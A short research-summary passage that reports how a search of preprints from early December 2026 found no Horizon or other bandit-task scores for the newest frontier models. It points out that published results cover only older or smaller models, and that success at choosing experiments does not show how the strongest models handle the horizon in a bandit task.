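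Searches of research preprints in early December 2026 found no scores on the Horizon task or other bandit tasks for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The most recent bandit results found, from Austin and colleagues in August, cover Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two open models. The published scores therefore describe older or smaller models. GPT-6 Astra has succeeded at choosing experiments, so the strongest models may not share these models' weaknesses, but that success does not show how they would respond to the horizon in a bandit task.
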